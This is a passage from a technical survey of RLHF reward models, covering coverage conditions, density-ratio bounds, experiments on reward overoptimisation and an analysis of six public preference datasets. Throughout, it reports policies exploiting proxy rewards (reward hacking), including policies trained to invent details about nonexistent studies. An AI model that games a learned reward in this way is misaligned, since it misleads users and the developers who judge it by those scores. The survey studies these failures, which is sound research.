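In the bounds, more comparisons of the same kind reduce the reward model's error but do not change the coverage factor. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Training for four passes over the same data made no difference, but one pass over four times as much data helped substantially, so the benefit came from the new comparisons rather than longer training. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for how $a$ and $b$ depend on the amount of data.

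Wang and colleagues trained proxies on 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons. With best-of-64 sampling, the share of the proxy gain that did not appear in the gold models' scores fell from 42% to 25% and then 17%. Sixteen times the data would cut an error of order $1/\sqrt N$ by a factor of four, but this share fell by a factor of 2.5. The two quantities differ, so the result doesn't contradict the bounds, but it suggests that adding more of the same kind of data has a limited effect. Wang and colleagues' larger datasets had more comparisons of every kind, unlike Zhu and colleagues' simulation, which kept a single decisive comparison however large the dataset grew and in which the greedy policy never improved.

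Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed the missing formula. In their model, the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. $N$ comparisons involve at most $2N$ responses, and a policy can only gain by choosing among those. If every response suits every prompt, the gain in standard deviations is therefore at most

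$$\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2N)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this ceiling only from 3.8 to 5.2, if $K$ is large enough not to matter. The formula also suggests that there is little to gain from a $K$ much above $\log N$, which is about 13 for 300,000 comparisons.

They tested the dependence on $N$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached for any $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log N}$ explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt N$ and 57.1% for $N$. A curve in $\log N$ explained 99.0%, too close to $\sqrt{\log N}$ to tell which form is right for this proxy. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log N}$ fitted the larger proxies better. The fits remained good when the labels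 followed the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them.

The good fit supports the formula more than the explanation behind it. If rewards were independent, the proxies could learn nothing about new responses from comparisons, but Aouad and colleagues evaluated them on new responses to new prompts, so they must have learned something general. The experiment also added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, and trained each proxy for one pass, with 600 comparisons per update. Prompt coverage and training length therefore both grew with $N$, from two prompts and one update for the smallest dataset to 1,000 prompts and 500 updates for the largest. A developer without a gold model could not pick the best $n$ in this way.

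### Which responses to compare

#### New comparisons against old

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) varied the response distribution $\mu$ by repeating the training cycle four times. In each round, the latest 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the answers, and a new proxy reward model was trained on the labelled answers. In the first round, the policy's gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200.

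By the fourth round, even a proxy trained on only the newest comparisons avoided this collapse, although it had no more data than the first-round proxy. The main change was that the responses now came from a trained policy, so they included the kind that optimisation produces. The theory of repeated sampling predicts this result, which is among the most direct experimental evidence that coverage matters, although this variant had only four random seeds.

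Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200, but the pool was four times as large. A sample of the pool the size of one round did only slightly better than the newest data alone, so most of the advantage of pooling probably came from having more data.

Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for each round and found that restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimised, although their responses were useful for training the next proxy.

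The gains flattened after three rounds. Gao and colleagues had used their curve to predict diminishing returns. Splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds should add $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score, so the second round adds $0.69\,bd$ and the fourth only $0.29\,bd$. But their calculation assumes that each round continues from the last one, which was the least reliable choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

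#### Diversity

Feature coverage depends on differences between the compared responses, so a dataset of only good responses can be uninformative. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tested something close to this by changing which language models supplied the responses. Using only the 15 largest of 30 models made the DPO-trained policy substantially worse. Responses from the 15 smallest worked reasonably well, and a pool of the five largest and five smallest was competitive with all 30. The paper suggests that the large models' responses differ too little to be informative. In the theory's notation, such pairs would make $\Sigma$ small in the direction of quality, though the experiment did not measure features.

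*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) studies mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. Such mixtures may work because the other models add diversity. To test this explanation, the team made the policy's own responses more diverse by asking for a different answer or sampling more randomly. This lowered the responses' quality and did not help. The paper concludes that diversity is not useful if it comes from low-reward responses.

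The two findings are compatible if policy quality depends on the contrast between good and bad responses. Extra bad responses provide that contrast only when the data also contain good ones, which is roughly what single-policy coverage requires. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly, and the success of the 15 smallest models complicates it unless their best responses were good enough.

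### A KL penalty on fresh samples

Song and colleagues compared DPO with HyPO, their variant with a KL penalty on fresh samples, which in theory should need only KL-ball coverage instead of all-policy coverage. On summarisation, each method made one pass through the data with three random seeds:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | Learned reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.17% | 0.16 | 44.90 |
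| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.44% | 0.37 | 27.07 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.39% | 2.43 | 68.95 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.50% | 2.51 | 48.98 |

For the larger model, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose by six points, more than three times the larger of the two standard deviations. The score from a separately trained reward model rose by less than one standard deviation, so relying on that score would have missed most of the improvement. When Song and colleagues trained for five passes instead of one, HyPO also kept the policy closer to the reference policy than DPO did.

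The results for general chat were weaker. DPO lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's average score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares responses with those of a fixed model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO.

The experiment shows that a penalty on fresh samples can help, but it doesn't show that better coverage is the reason, because nobody measured the coverage constants. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives another reason why reinforcement learning with a reward model often beats fitting the policy directly. On many tasks, judging a response is simpler than writing one, so learning a reward model takes less data than learning a policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some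 simple reward model. This would also explain part of the gap between HyPO and PPO, because HyPO has no separate reward model.

### Training new policies on an old reward model

A policy can perform well even if the reward model trained with it is wrong about everything the policy no longer does. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tests for such errors by freezing learned rewards and using them to train new policies from random starting points. The experiments use simulated control tasks whose true reward is known exactly, so the results do not depend on a gold model.

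In one task, a simulated robot called HalfCheetah learns to run. McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of data collection, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. The comparisons covered the whole range of rewards after 1 million steps but were concentrated on high-reward behaviour after 8 million. The researchers suggest that a reward model trained on such concentrated data gives little guidance to a policy that starts out behaving badly.

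In the terms of the theory, the concentrated data covered good behaviour well but few other policies. Single-policy coverage is enough for pessimistic methods, but the policies trained here simply maximised the learned reward. The effect may be milder for language models, which usually start from a competent reference policy rather than random behaviour, but it is still relevant to developers who reuse a public reward model, as *Rufus-Air* did. McKinney and colleagues found no significant effect of training length in a simpler environment with few states.

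In that simpler setting, the agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms, and the data contained little about the other room. Single reward models sometimes assigned falsely high rewards to that other room, and many of the new policies then earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward models reduced these errors, and every new policy did at least as well as the original one.

Combining reward models has been less reliable for language models. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the proxies from successive rounds did not clearly improve on using the latest one. Wang and colleagues rewarded the policy with the lower of two proxies' scores, a simple form of pessimism. The policy's win rate against the starting model was 61.4%, compared with 66.6% when training on one proxy. Taking the minimum helps only where the two proxies' scores differ, and neither proxy could distinguish true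 statements from false ones.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the retraining test on rewards it had corrected using feedback. New policies reached near-optimal performance in three simulated environments. In one of them, glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, so the repaired reward was not good enough for that much optimisation.

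### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

The four-line proof assumes that training maximises the learned reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study training that stops before reaching that maximum, as it usually does. The policy gradient depends on how much the learned reward varies across the policy's own responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the learned reward under the starting policy.

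A perfectly accurate reward model can still have low variance under the reference policy. In the three-response example, a reward model that scores A, B and C at 0.51, 0.5 and 0 ranks them perfectly, but its variance is about 0.0003, compared with 0.063 for the true reward, because it barely separates the two common responses. This makes the lower bound on training time about six times as large as with the true reward. Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow on a problem where training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast, because the inaccurate one gives a single good response a much higher reward than all others.

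Their main experiment varied how many of the comparisons came from the policy's own responses and how many came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from many models. The policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and a gold model relabelled all the comparisons. The table includes three of the five mixtures, the gold model itself, and a version of the gold model that keeps its ranking but compresses the differences.

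| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, one proxy beat training on the gold model directly. On UltraFeedback, the correlation with the gain in true reward after one epoch was 0.83 for variance and −0.51 for accuracy. An average of the two had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, and the artificial compressed one influences them heavily.

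The advantage of high variance was temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and could decline. The experiment shows that a reward model with a better guarantee can produce a worse policy after a fixed amount of training. This does not contradict the regret bounds, because they describe the policy that training eventually reaches.

The table also shows how coverage affected accuracy. The reward model trained without any of the policy's own responses was 13 points more accurate on UltraFeedback than the one trained only on them, but 7 points less accurate on the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like the first tended to train policies badly and cause overoptimisation.

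#### Equal accuracy, different faults

Wang and colleagues compared two proxies with the same held-out accuracy, 79.8%, built on Qwen and Llama base models. The training prompts rarely included questions without an answer, so the researchers asked the trained policies about 300 nonexistent things, such as studies, laws and companies. Policies trained on the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained on the Llama proxy did so in only 17% to 30% of cases, but they also failed to answer 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

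The starting models already invented details in 83% and 95% of cases, so the Llama proxy changed behaviour more. Still, proxies with the same accuracy on the same distribution led to opposite faults on prompts that the data hardly covered. As in the counterexamples, the comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined, and something else, here probably the base model, determines it.

These results also qualify the finding from *RewardBench 2* that policies do worse when the reward model starts from a different base model than the policy. Wang and colleagues' proxies scored responses from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but a proxy was no easier to exploit when the policy came from the same family. Wang and colleagues trained every proxy on equal shares of responses from three families, so part of the effect in *RewardBench 2* may come from differences in training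 data.

#### Benchmark scores and human votes

Benchmarks rank reward models by accuracy on fixed sets of responses, so their rankings need not match the quality of the resulting policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, measured how closely three benchmarks' rankings matched policy quality. The best had a rank correlation of 0.26 under best-of-$n$ and 0.37 under PPO, while the other two stayed below 0.15. *RewardBench 2* found a strong correlation for best-of-$n$, but a high score did not guarantee a good policy under PPO. One possible reason for this difference is that best-of-$n$ limits density ratios.

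Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, measured policy quality with human votes instead of a gold model. They trained the same language model with several reward models and put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous responses. Among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policy performance in these votes.

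Frick and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ on tasks where a program can check the answer. On a set of coding problems, many reward models picked correct answers less often as $n$ grew towards 32. Best-of-32 makes no response more than 32 times as probable as it was under the policy being sampled, so overoptimisation does not require the extremely large density ratios of the worst-case examples. However, the reward models were trained on other data, and the ratios relative to those data could have been far higher.

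## Whether real preference datasets meet the conditions

The coverage conditions compare a policy with the process that produced the data. Checking them requires knowing the probability that this process assigns to a given response, but preference datasets usually contain only the text. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reported that nobody had measured and compared public preference datasets, and proposed metrics for their scale, label noise and information content. Still, the papers that introduced the datasets give enough detail to test several of the conditions.

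### Six public datasets

The oldest of the six is the set of summarisation comparisons that Song and colleagues used to test HyPO. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid contractors to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries came from the people who wrote the posts and from 20 different policies, which the team chose as the project went along, without a systematic plan. When the paper's counts are added up by source, 44% of pairs include a human-written summary and 23% include one from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Only 27% compare two summaries from the same supervised model.

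*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduced HH-RLHF, the dialogue data from which *Rufus-Air* took its prompts. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. Nearly all the responses came from 52-billion-parameter models. About 86,000 comparisons used a model with no preference training, and 54,000 used the samples that an early reward model scored highest out of several (usually 16). The last 22,000 used policies that the team retrained roughly every week.

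For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human labellers. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4 itself. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to write their own prompts, often about values or controversial subjects, and to rate the answers of 21 models.

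Two larger efforts followed in 2025. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, recruited specialists, such as software engineers for the coding prompts, and collected three to five labels for each pair. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries choose among four responses. Two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English.

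| Dataset | Comparisons | Prompts | Who wrote the responses | Who labelled them | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 64,832 | From a pool of 123,169 posts | Reddit users and 20 policies | Contractors | 72% between labellers |
| HH-RLHF | 162,000 | One per dialogue turn | 52B models at three stages | Crowdworkers | 63% with researchers |
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 63,967 | 17 models | GPT-4 | 59.7% with people, ties included |
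| PRISM | 68,371 rated responses | 27,172 | 21 models | 1,500 participants | One rater per prompt |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | One per comparison | 17 models | Over 6,400 specialists | Weighted kappa of 0.89 after filtering |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 2,582 with at least 10 annotators, and many others | Mostly a model told to vary its answers | 3,603 annotators | Measurable on the shared prompts |

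### What a KL divergence implies about density ratios

Papers on preference training often report the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. This puts a floor under the average density ratio. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so with $w=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]\;\ge\;e^{\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log w]}=e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

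The 1.4-billion-parameter model that Song and colleagues trained with DPO on the summarisation data had a divergence of 44.9, so its average density ratio is at least $3\times10^{19}$. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the divergence is at least 0.85 per token. The policy made each token it chose only about 2.3 times as probable as before, in the geometric mean, but these factors multiply over a whole summary.

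The earlier regret bound based on average ratios is at least $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]\,\varepsilon/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error in reward differences. If, optimistically, $N$ comparisons reduce $\varepsilon$ to $1/N$, then $N$ must be at least 50 times the average ratio $\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]$ for the bound to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1. The next table applies this calculation to three policies from Song and colleagues and three from Stiennon and colleagues, treating the reference policy as the source of the data.

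| Policy | KL divergence | Average ratio, at least | Comparisons needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early PPO policy, 1.3B | 1.8 | 6 | 300 |
| Final PPO policy, 6.7B | 14.0 | 1.2 million | 60 million |
| PPO policy with a weak penalty, 1.3B | 19.0 | 180 million | 9 billion |
| HyPO, 1.4B | 27.1 | $6\times10^{11}$ | $3\times10^{13}$ |
| DPO, 1.4B | 44.9 | $3\times10^{19}$ | $1.6\times10^{21}$ |
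| DPO, 2.8B | 69.0 | $9\times10^{29}$ | $4\times10^{31}$ |

Collecting enough comparisons for the smaller DPO model would take more than 6,000 years, even if everyone alive labelled one pair a second. Song and colleagues trained on 92,900 comparisons. With that many, the bound cannot guarantee a regret of 0.1 for any policy whose divergence exceeds about 7.5. Below 7.5 it may or may not give that guarantee, because the exponential of the divergence is only a lower limit on the ratio. The constants for all-policy and KL-ball coverage are at least as large, so the bounds based on them fail in the same cases.

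#### The reference policy did not write the data

Song and colleagues computed the divergence between the trained policy and their supervised model on the whole validation split of the human-written summaries, about 6,450 posts. The calculation above has a gap because their theory assumes that the supervised model also generated the summaries being compared. That model was a fine-tuned version of Pythia, an open family of language models, but the summaries in the dataset came from Reddit users and from OpenAI's models several years earlier.

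The bound needs the divergence from the data distribution $\mu$, which differs from the reported one by a second term:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right].$$

This term can be positive or negative. To bring 44.9 down to 7.5, the process behind the dataset would have to make the DPO model's summaries about $10^{16}$ times as probable as the Pythia model does, in the geometric mean. Something like this could happen if the dataset contained many samples from a very similar policy. About 18% of its summaries come from policies trained by reinforcement learning, but there is no evidence that a DPO-trained Pythia model writes the same summaries. The true ratio is therefore unknown, but it is very unlikely to be small enough for the bound to be useful.

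A policy can be good even when the ratio is huge. People preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' final 6.7-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones about 65% of the time after controlling for length, even though the policy's divergence was 14. The coverage conditions are sufficient but not necessary for low regret, so something that density ratios do not measure must have made that policy good, and shared features are the obvious candidate.

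### Coverage of the models that wrote the responses

Single-policy coverage is much easier to meet. If one policy $\pi$ generated a share $s$ of the responses, and the choice of policy did not depend on the prompt, then $\mu(y\mid x)\ge s\,\pi(y\mid x)$. The density ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ is then at most $1/s$ for every response that $\pi$ can generate, however long.

In UltraFeedback, each of the 17 models wrote about one seventeenth of the responses, so the density ratio of each is at most 17. This includes GPT-4, probably the best model in the pool. In the summarisation data, people wrote about 22% of the summaries, so a policy that summarises like a Reddit user has a ratio of at most about 4.6. The bounds for pessimistic methods depend on the square root of the ratio, so coverage contributes a factor of about 4 for GPT-4, compared with nearly 6 billion for the DPO model above.

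These guarantees only compare the trained policy with the models that wrote the data, so with UltraFeedback a developer could at best guarantee doing about as well as GPT-4 did in 2023. A developer whose reference policy is already better than all 17 of UltraFeedback's models gains nothing from them. The guarantees also require a pessimistic method, and ordinary DPO and PPO are not pessimistic. χPO, the most practical of the pessimistic methods, assumes that the data come from the reference policy, which for UltraFeedback would have to be the mixture of all 17 models.

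The way a team collects responses can also restrict which policies the data cover. Kirk and colleagues told every model in PRISM to answer in 50 words or fewer, to reduce fatigue and keep length from influencing the ratings. PRISM therefore covers short answers from 21 models but provides little evidence about the long answers those models would normally give.

In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of two replies at each turn. The conversation continued from that reply, so later prompts mostly follow bad replies. Bai and colleagues chose this design to explore bad behaviour thoroughly but concluded that it was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. They recommend that others let workers choose the better response.

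### Whether the compared responses differ enough

Feature coverage can hold even for responses that are absent from the data. With 4,000 features, the matrix $\Sigma$ can be invertible only if the data contain at least 4,000 independent feature differences. All six datasets have many more comparisons than that, so their size doesn't rule out coverage. Four responses to a prompt form six pairs but only three independent differences, so UltraFeedback's 340,025 pairs contain at most 191,901 independent differences, which is still well above 4,000.

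The factor $\sqrt{d/n}$ is then about 0.14 for UltraFeedback and 0.31 for HelpSteer3-Preference, not counting the constant for the reward range. But for policies that differ in the worst-covered direction, the bound scales as $d/\sqrt n$, which is about 9 for UltraFeedback and 20 for HelpSteer3-Preference. Whether feature coverage helps therefore depends on how much the pairs vary in each direction.

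#### A direction that the data miss

Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured this variation along two directions from the World Values Survey: traditional against secular-rational values, and survival values (economic and physical security) against self-expression. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, preferences between chatbot answers varied widely along both. The team then sampled four responses from each of 21 language models to the same everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. On average, only 15% of the sets of four contained a response that leaned towards traditional values, and only 30% contained one that leaned towards survival values.

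Labellers can't express a preference that none of the candidate responses reflects. Sampling more randomly did not reliably help, because different wording often expresses the same values. Asking a single model to write four responses representing diverse values worked much better, raising the two figures to 60% and 53%.

To test the effect on training, the team made three versions of PRISM with the same prompts. The candidate responses came from one model, from PRISM's original 21 models, or from one model told to vary its responses. A GPT-4o judge labelled all three versions according to a chosen value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two versions beat the original model only slightly more often than chance, while those trained on the varied responses won around 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so its errors could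 inflate the win rates, but they should affect all three versions.

This is the clearest evidence that a real dataset can lack feature coverage in a direction that matters. It also shows that single-policy coverage does not guarantee feature coverage, since sampling from 21 models covers all 21 policies even if their responses are nearly identical in the direction of interest. PRISM's later dialogue turns have a similar weakness, because both responses come from the model that the participant rated highest at the start. Kirk and colleagues found that these responses were more alike in style and content than those in the first turn, and received closer ratings.

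#### Estimates of coverage and uncertainty

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can compute single-policy coverage of the best policy exactly, because the best policy is unknown. It suggests estimated density ratios, effective sample sizes and leverage scores as substitutes.

The effective sample size is roughly the number of comparisons divided by the average density ratio. For the summarisation policy with a divergence of 14, it would be at most 0.05 of a comparison if the supervised model had written all the data. An estimate from the recorded responses would not show this, because the responses that make the ratio large are missing from the dataset and the usual formula never gives less than one.

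Leverage scores measure how unusual a response's features are compared with those in the data. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) computes such a score from the reward model's last-layer embedding $e(x,y)$. Up to a constant, the uncertainty is

$$\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1}e(x,y)},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{i}\;\sum_{y'\in\{y_{i,+},\,y_{i,-}\}}e(x_i,y')\,e(x_i,y')^\top.$$

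The paper reports that this quantity tracks the gap between the learned and true rewards, and so indicates overoptimisation. Calculating it takes little extra compute because it needs only embeddings that the reward model already produces.

$M$ sums the embeddings of individual responses rather than the differences between compared responses, so a feature can appear well measured even when the comparisons reveal nothing about its weight. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) avoids this problem by defining the matrix from the differences between preferred and rejected responses, but the paper's confidence set uses the features of the supervised fine-tuning responses.

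Another approach is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) did this with ten independently trained models and found that the variance of their scores differed substantially across prompt-response pairs. A single accuracy figure for a dataset does not show this variation.

Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the models. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other. Because the two models were trained on different comparisons, a gap between their scores can reveal errors that came from chance in one half of the data, but not errors that both halves shared, for instance because neither contained a certain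 kind of response.

### What the agreement rates say about the labels

The agreement rates in the table are not comparable with one another because some count ties, some compare labellers with researchers, and one was measured after heavy filtering. But within a dataset, they can help test the assumed preference model.

If labellers share one reward and each picks the better summary with probability $p$, two labellers agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. The 72% agreement in the summarisation data then implies $p\approx0.83$ if all pairs are equally hard, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.6 in the Bradley-Terry model. If researchers are as noisy as labellers, taking the majority of three labels should raise agreement with a researcher from 72% to about 78%. Stiennon and colleagues observed a rise to 77%.

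That is a good fit, but it does not show that labellers share a reward. The numbers would be the same if 83% of people always preferred one summary and 17% always preferred the other. Telling noise from lasting disagreement would take repeated labels from the same person. The InstructGPT figures have the same ambiguity. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labellers who had produced none of the training data agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than those who had.

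Calibration cannot settle the question either. Bai and colleagues checked whether the difference in learned reward between two responses predicts how often the preferred one wins. The results closely followed the logistic curve for the helpfulness data, but the model was slightly underconfident when the harmlessness data was mixed in. This evidence supports the Bradley-Terry formula as a description of average choices on responses like those in the data. But a reward model fitted to people whose values differ can be perfectly calibrated and still rank the wrong answer first, as in the earlier example of short and long answers.

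#### How filtering changes the data

HelpSteer3-Preference has the highest reported agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa is 0 when labellers agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more. Wang, Zeng and colleagues first kept the three labels that agreed best for each pair, then removed pairs on which even these three differed widely. They attribute the high kappa partly to this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control. It measures how consistent the published labels are, and is a much weaker guide to how often two specialists agree on a new pair.

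Filtering removes careless labels, but it also removes prompts on which competent people want different things. The prompt distribution $\rho_{\mathrm{label}}$ then contains fewer contested questions than the ordinary prompts used to train the policy. HH-RLHF has a milder version of this problem because it leaves out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. Near-ties are therefore rare, and reward gaps may look larger than they are.

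The benefits of filtering are uncertain too. Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter the summarisation data generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than others, but including them was still better than leaving them out.

#### Labels from GPT-4

To check UltraFeedback's labels, Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from three other sets. Judges could declare a tie, so random answers would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. GPT-4 matched the students' majority vote more often (68.6%) than any student matched the majority of the judges (60% to 63%).

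On this measure GPT-4 is as good a labeller as a student, but its errors may be more harmful because a single labeller's consistent preference becomes part of the learned reward, while random mistakes by many people average out as a dataset grows. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses, and it wrote some of the responses in UltraFeedback. A policy trained on UltraFeedback could therefore have low regret by GPT-4's standards but higher regret by people's.

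### Accuracy on other prompts and responses

Testing a reward model on a second dataset gives some idea of how far its accuracy extends beyond the first. Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback, with and without the training data from three other sets of human comparisons, and tested both versions on those three sets and a fourth.

| Test data | Trained on UltraFeedback only | With three other datasets added | Added to training? |
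|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 66.7% | 71.0% | Yes |
| Summarisation | 66.8% | 74.0% | Yes |
| Stanford SHP (online forums) | 68.4% | 73.7% | Yes |
| WebGPT (answers based on web searches) | 65.1% | 65.2% | No |

The accuracies in the first column are well above chance, so the reward model learned something general from GPT-4's labels. Noisy labels also limit how high accuracy can go. Adding the other datasets raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points on their own test sets but barely changed it on WebGPT. More data helped where it covered the test distribution, as the theory predicts, although the added data also taught the model how each dataset's labellers judge.

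Larger shifts can reduce accuracy nearly to chance. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared two reward models trained on a mathematics dataset, an explicit generative one and an implicit one of the kind DPO defines.

| Test | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Token-level shift | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| Different domain | 56.3% | 51.7% |

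The two models appear equally good on the original distribution, but the implicit model does little better than guessing when only the wording changes. DPO's reward is a function of the probabilities of particular tokens, so it may not carry over to the same content in other words. This is a practical reason, in addition to the theoretical ones, why DPO depends more on coverage. Neither kind of model does well in a new domain, which suggests that a dataset limited to one subject does not cover others through shared features.

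Labelling instructions can shift as well. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and those trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on helpfulness. Training on both removed most of the conflict. In a separate test that included human-written answers, the reward model did well overall, with 86% accuracy, but in a few cases it scored thorough-sounding answers with subtle errors much higher than honest admissions of ignorance. It was trained only on model responses, which may explain these failures.

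The reward model's accuracy also falls as responses improve. Bai and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that it fell as they raised the threshold. Part of this decline is unavoidable because two excellent responses are hard to tell apart, but the data also contained few excellent responses. Training moves the policy towards such responses, so average accuracy on the dataset overstates how well the reward model can guide the policy late in training. Weekly retraining on new comparisons helped by adding more high-quality responses to the data.

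None of these tests isolates the effect of density ratios. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) measured the differences among the public datasets, which include HelpSteer3-Preference, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Prompt lengths, response lengths, sources and labelling rules all differ between datasets at once. The paper therefore treats its cross-dataset test as a compound shift and does not attribute the loss of accuracy to any single cause.

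### What publishers could record

Recording the probability of each response when sampling it would take almost no extra computation, since the model computes it anyway. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses these probabilities to retrain the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to comparisons whose responses the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chat, but it requires the original probability of every response in the training data. The paper lists this as a limitation for preference data from other policies.

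When a dataset mixes responses from several models, the probability of a response under the model that wrote it is enough to usefully bound a new policy's density ratio. In UltraFeedback, the data distribution gives each response at least one seventeenth of the probability that its own model does, so the new policy's density ratio on that response is at most 17 times its ratio to that model. Computing the ratio exactly would require scoring all 255,864 responses under all 17 models, or about 4.3 million evaluations. Best-of-$n$ responses also require knowing $n$ and the reward model that selected them. Human-written responses have no known probability, but recording their share of the data is enough for the single-policy argument.

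Stored probabilities cover only the responses in the dataset. To estimate the average density ratio of a new policy, a developer must sample responses from that policy and compute their probability under the models that produced the data. The developer therefore needs access to those models, with the exact version, system prompt and sampling settings. Kirk and colleagues document these details for PRISM, but 12 of its 21 models were available only through commercial services, which may withdraw them. Sampling settings matter because some sampling methods never choose unlikely tokens. Any response containing such a token then has probability zero under the model that produced the data, which makes its density ratio infinite.

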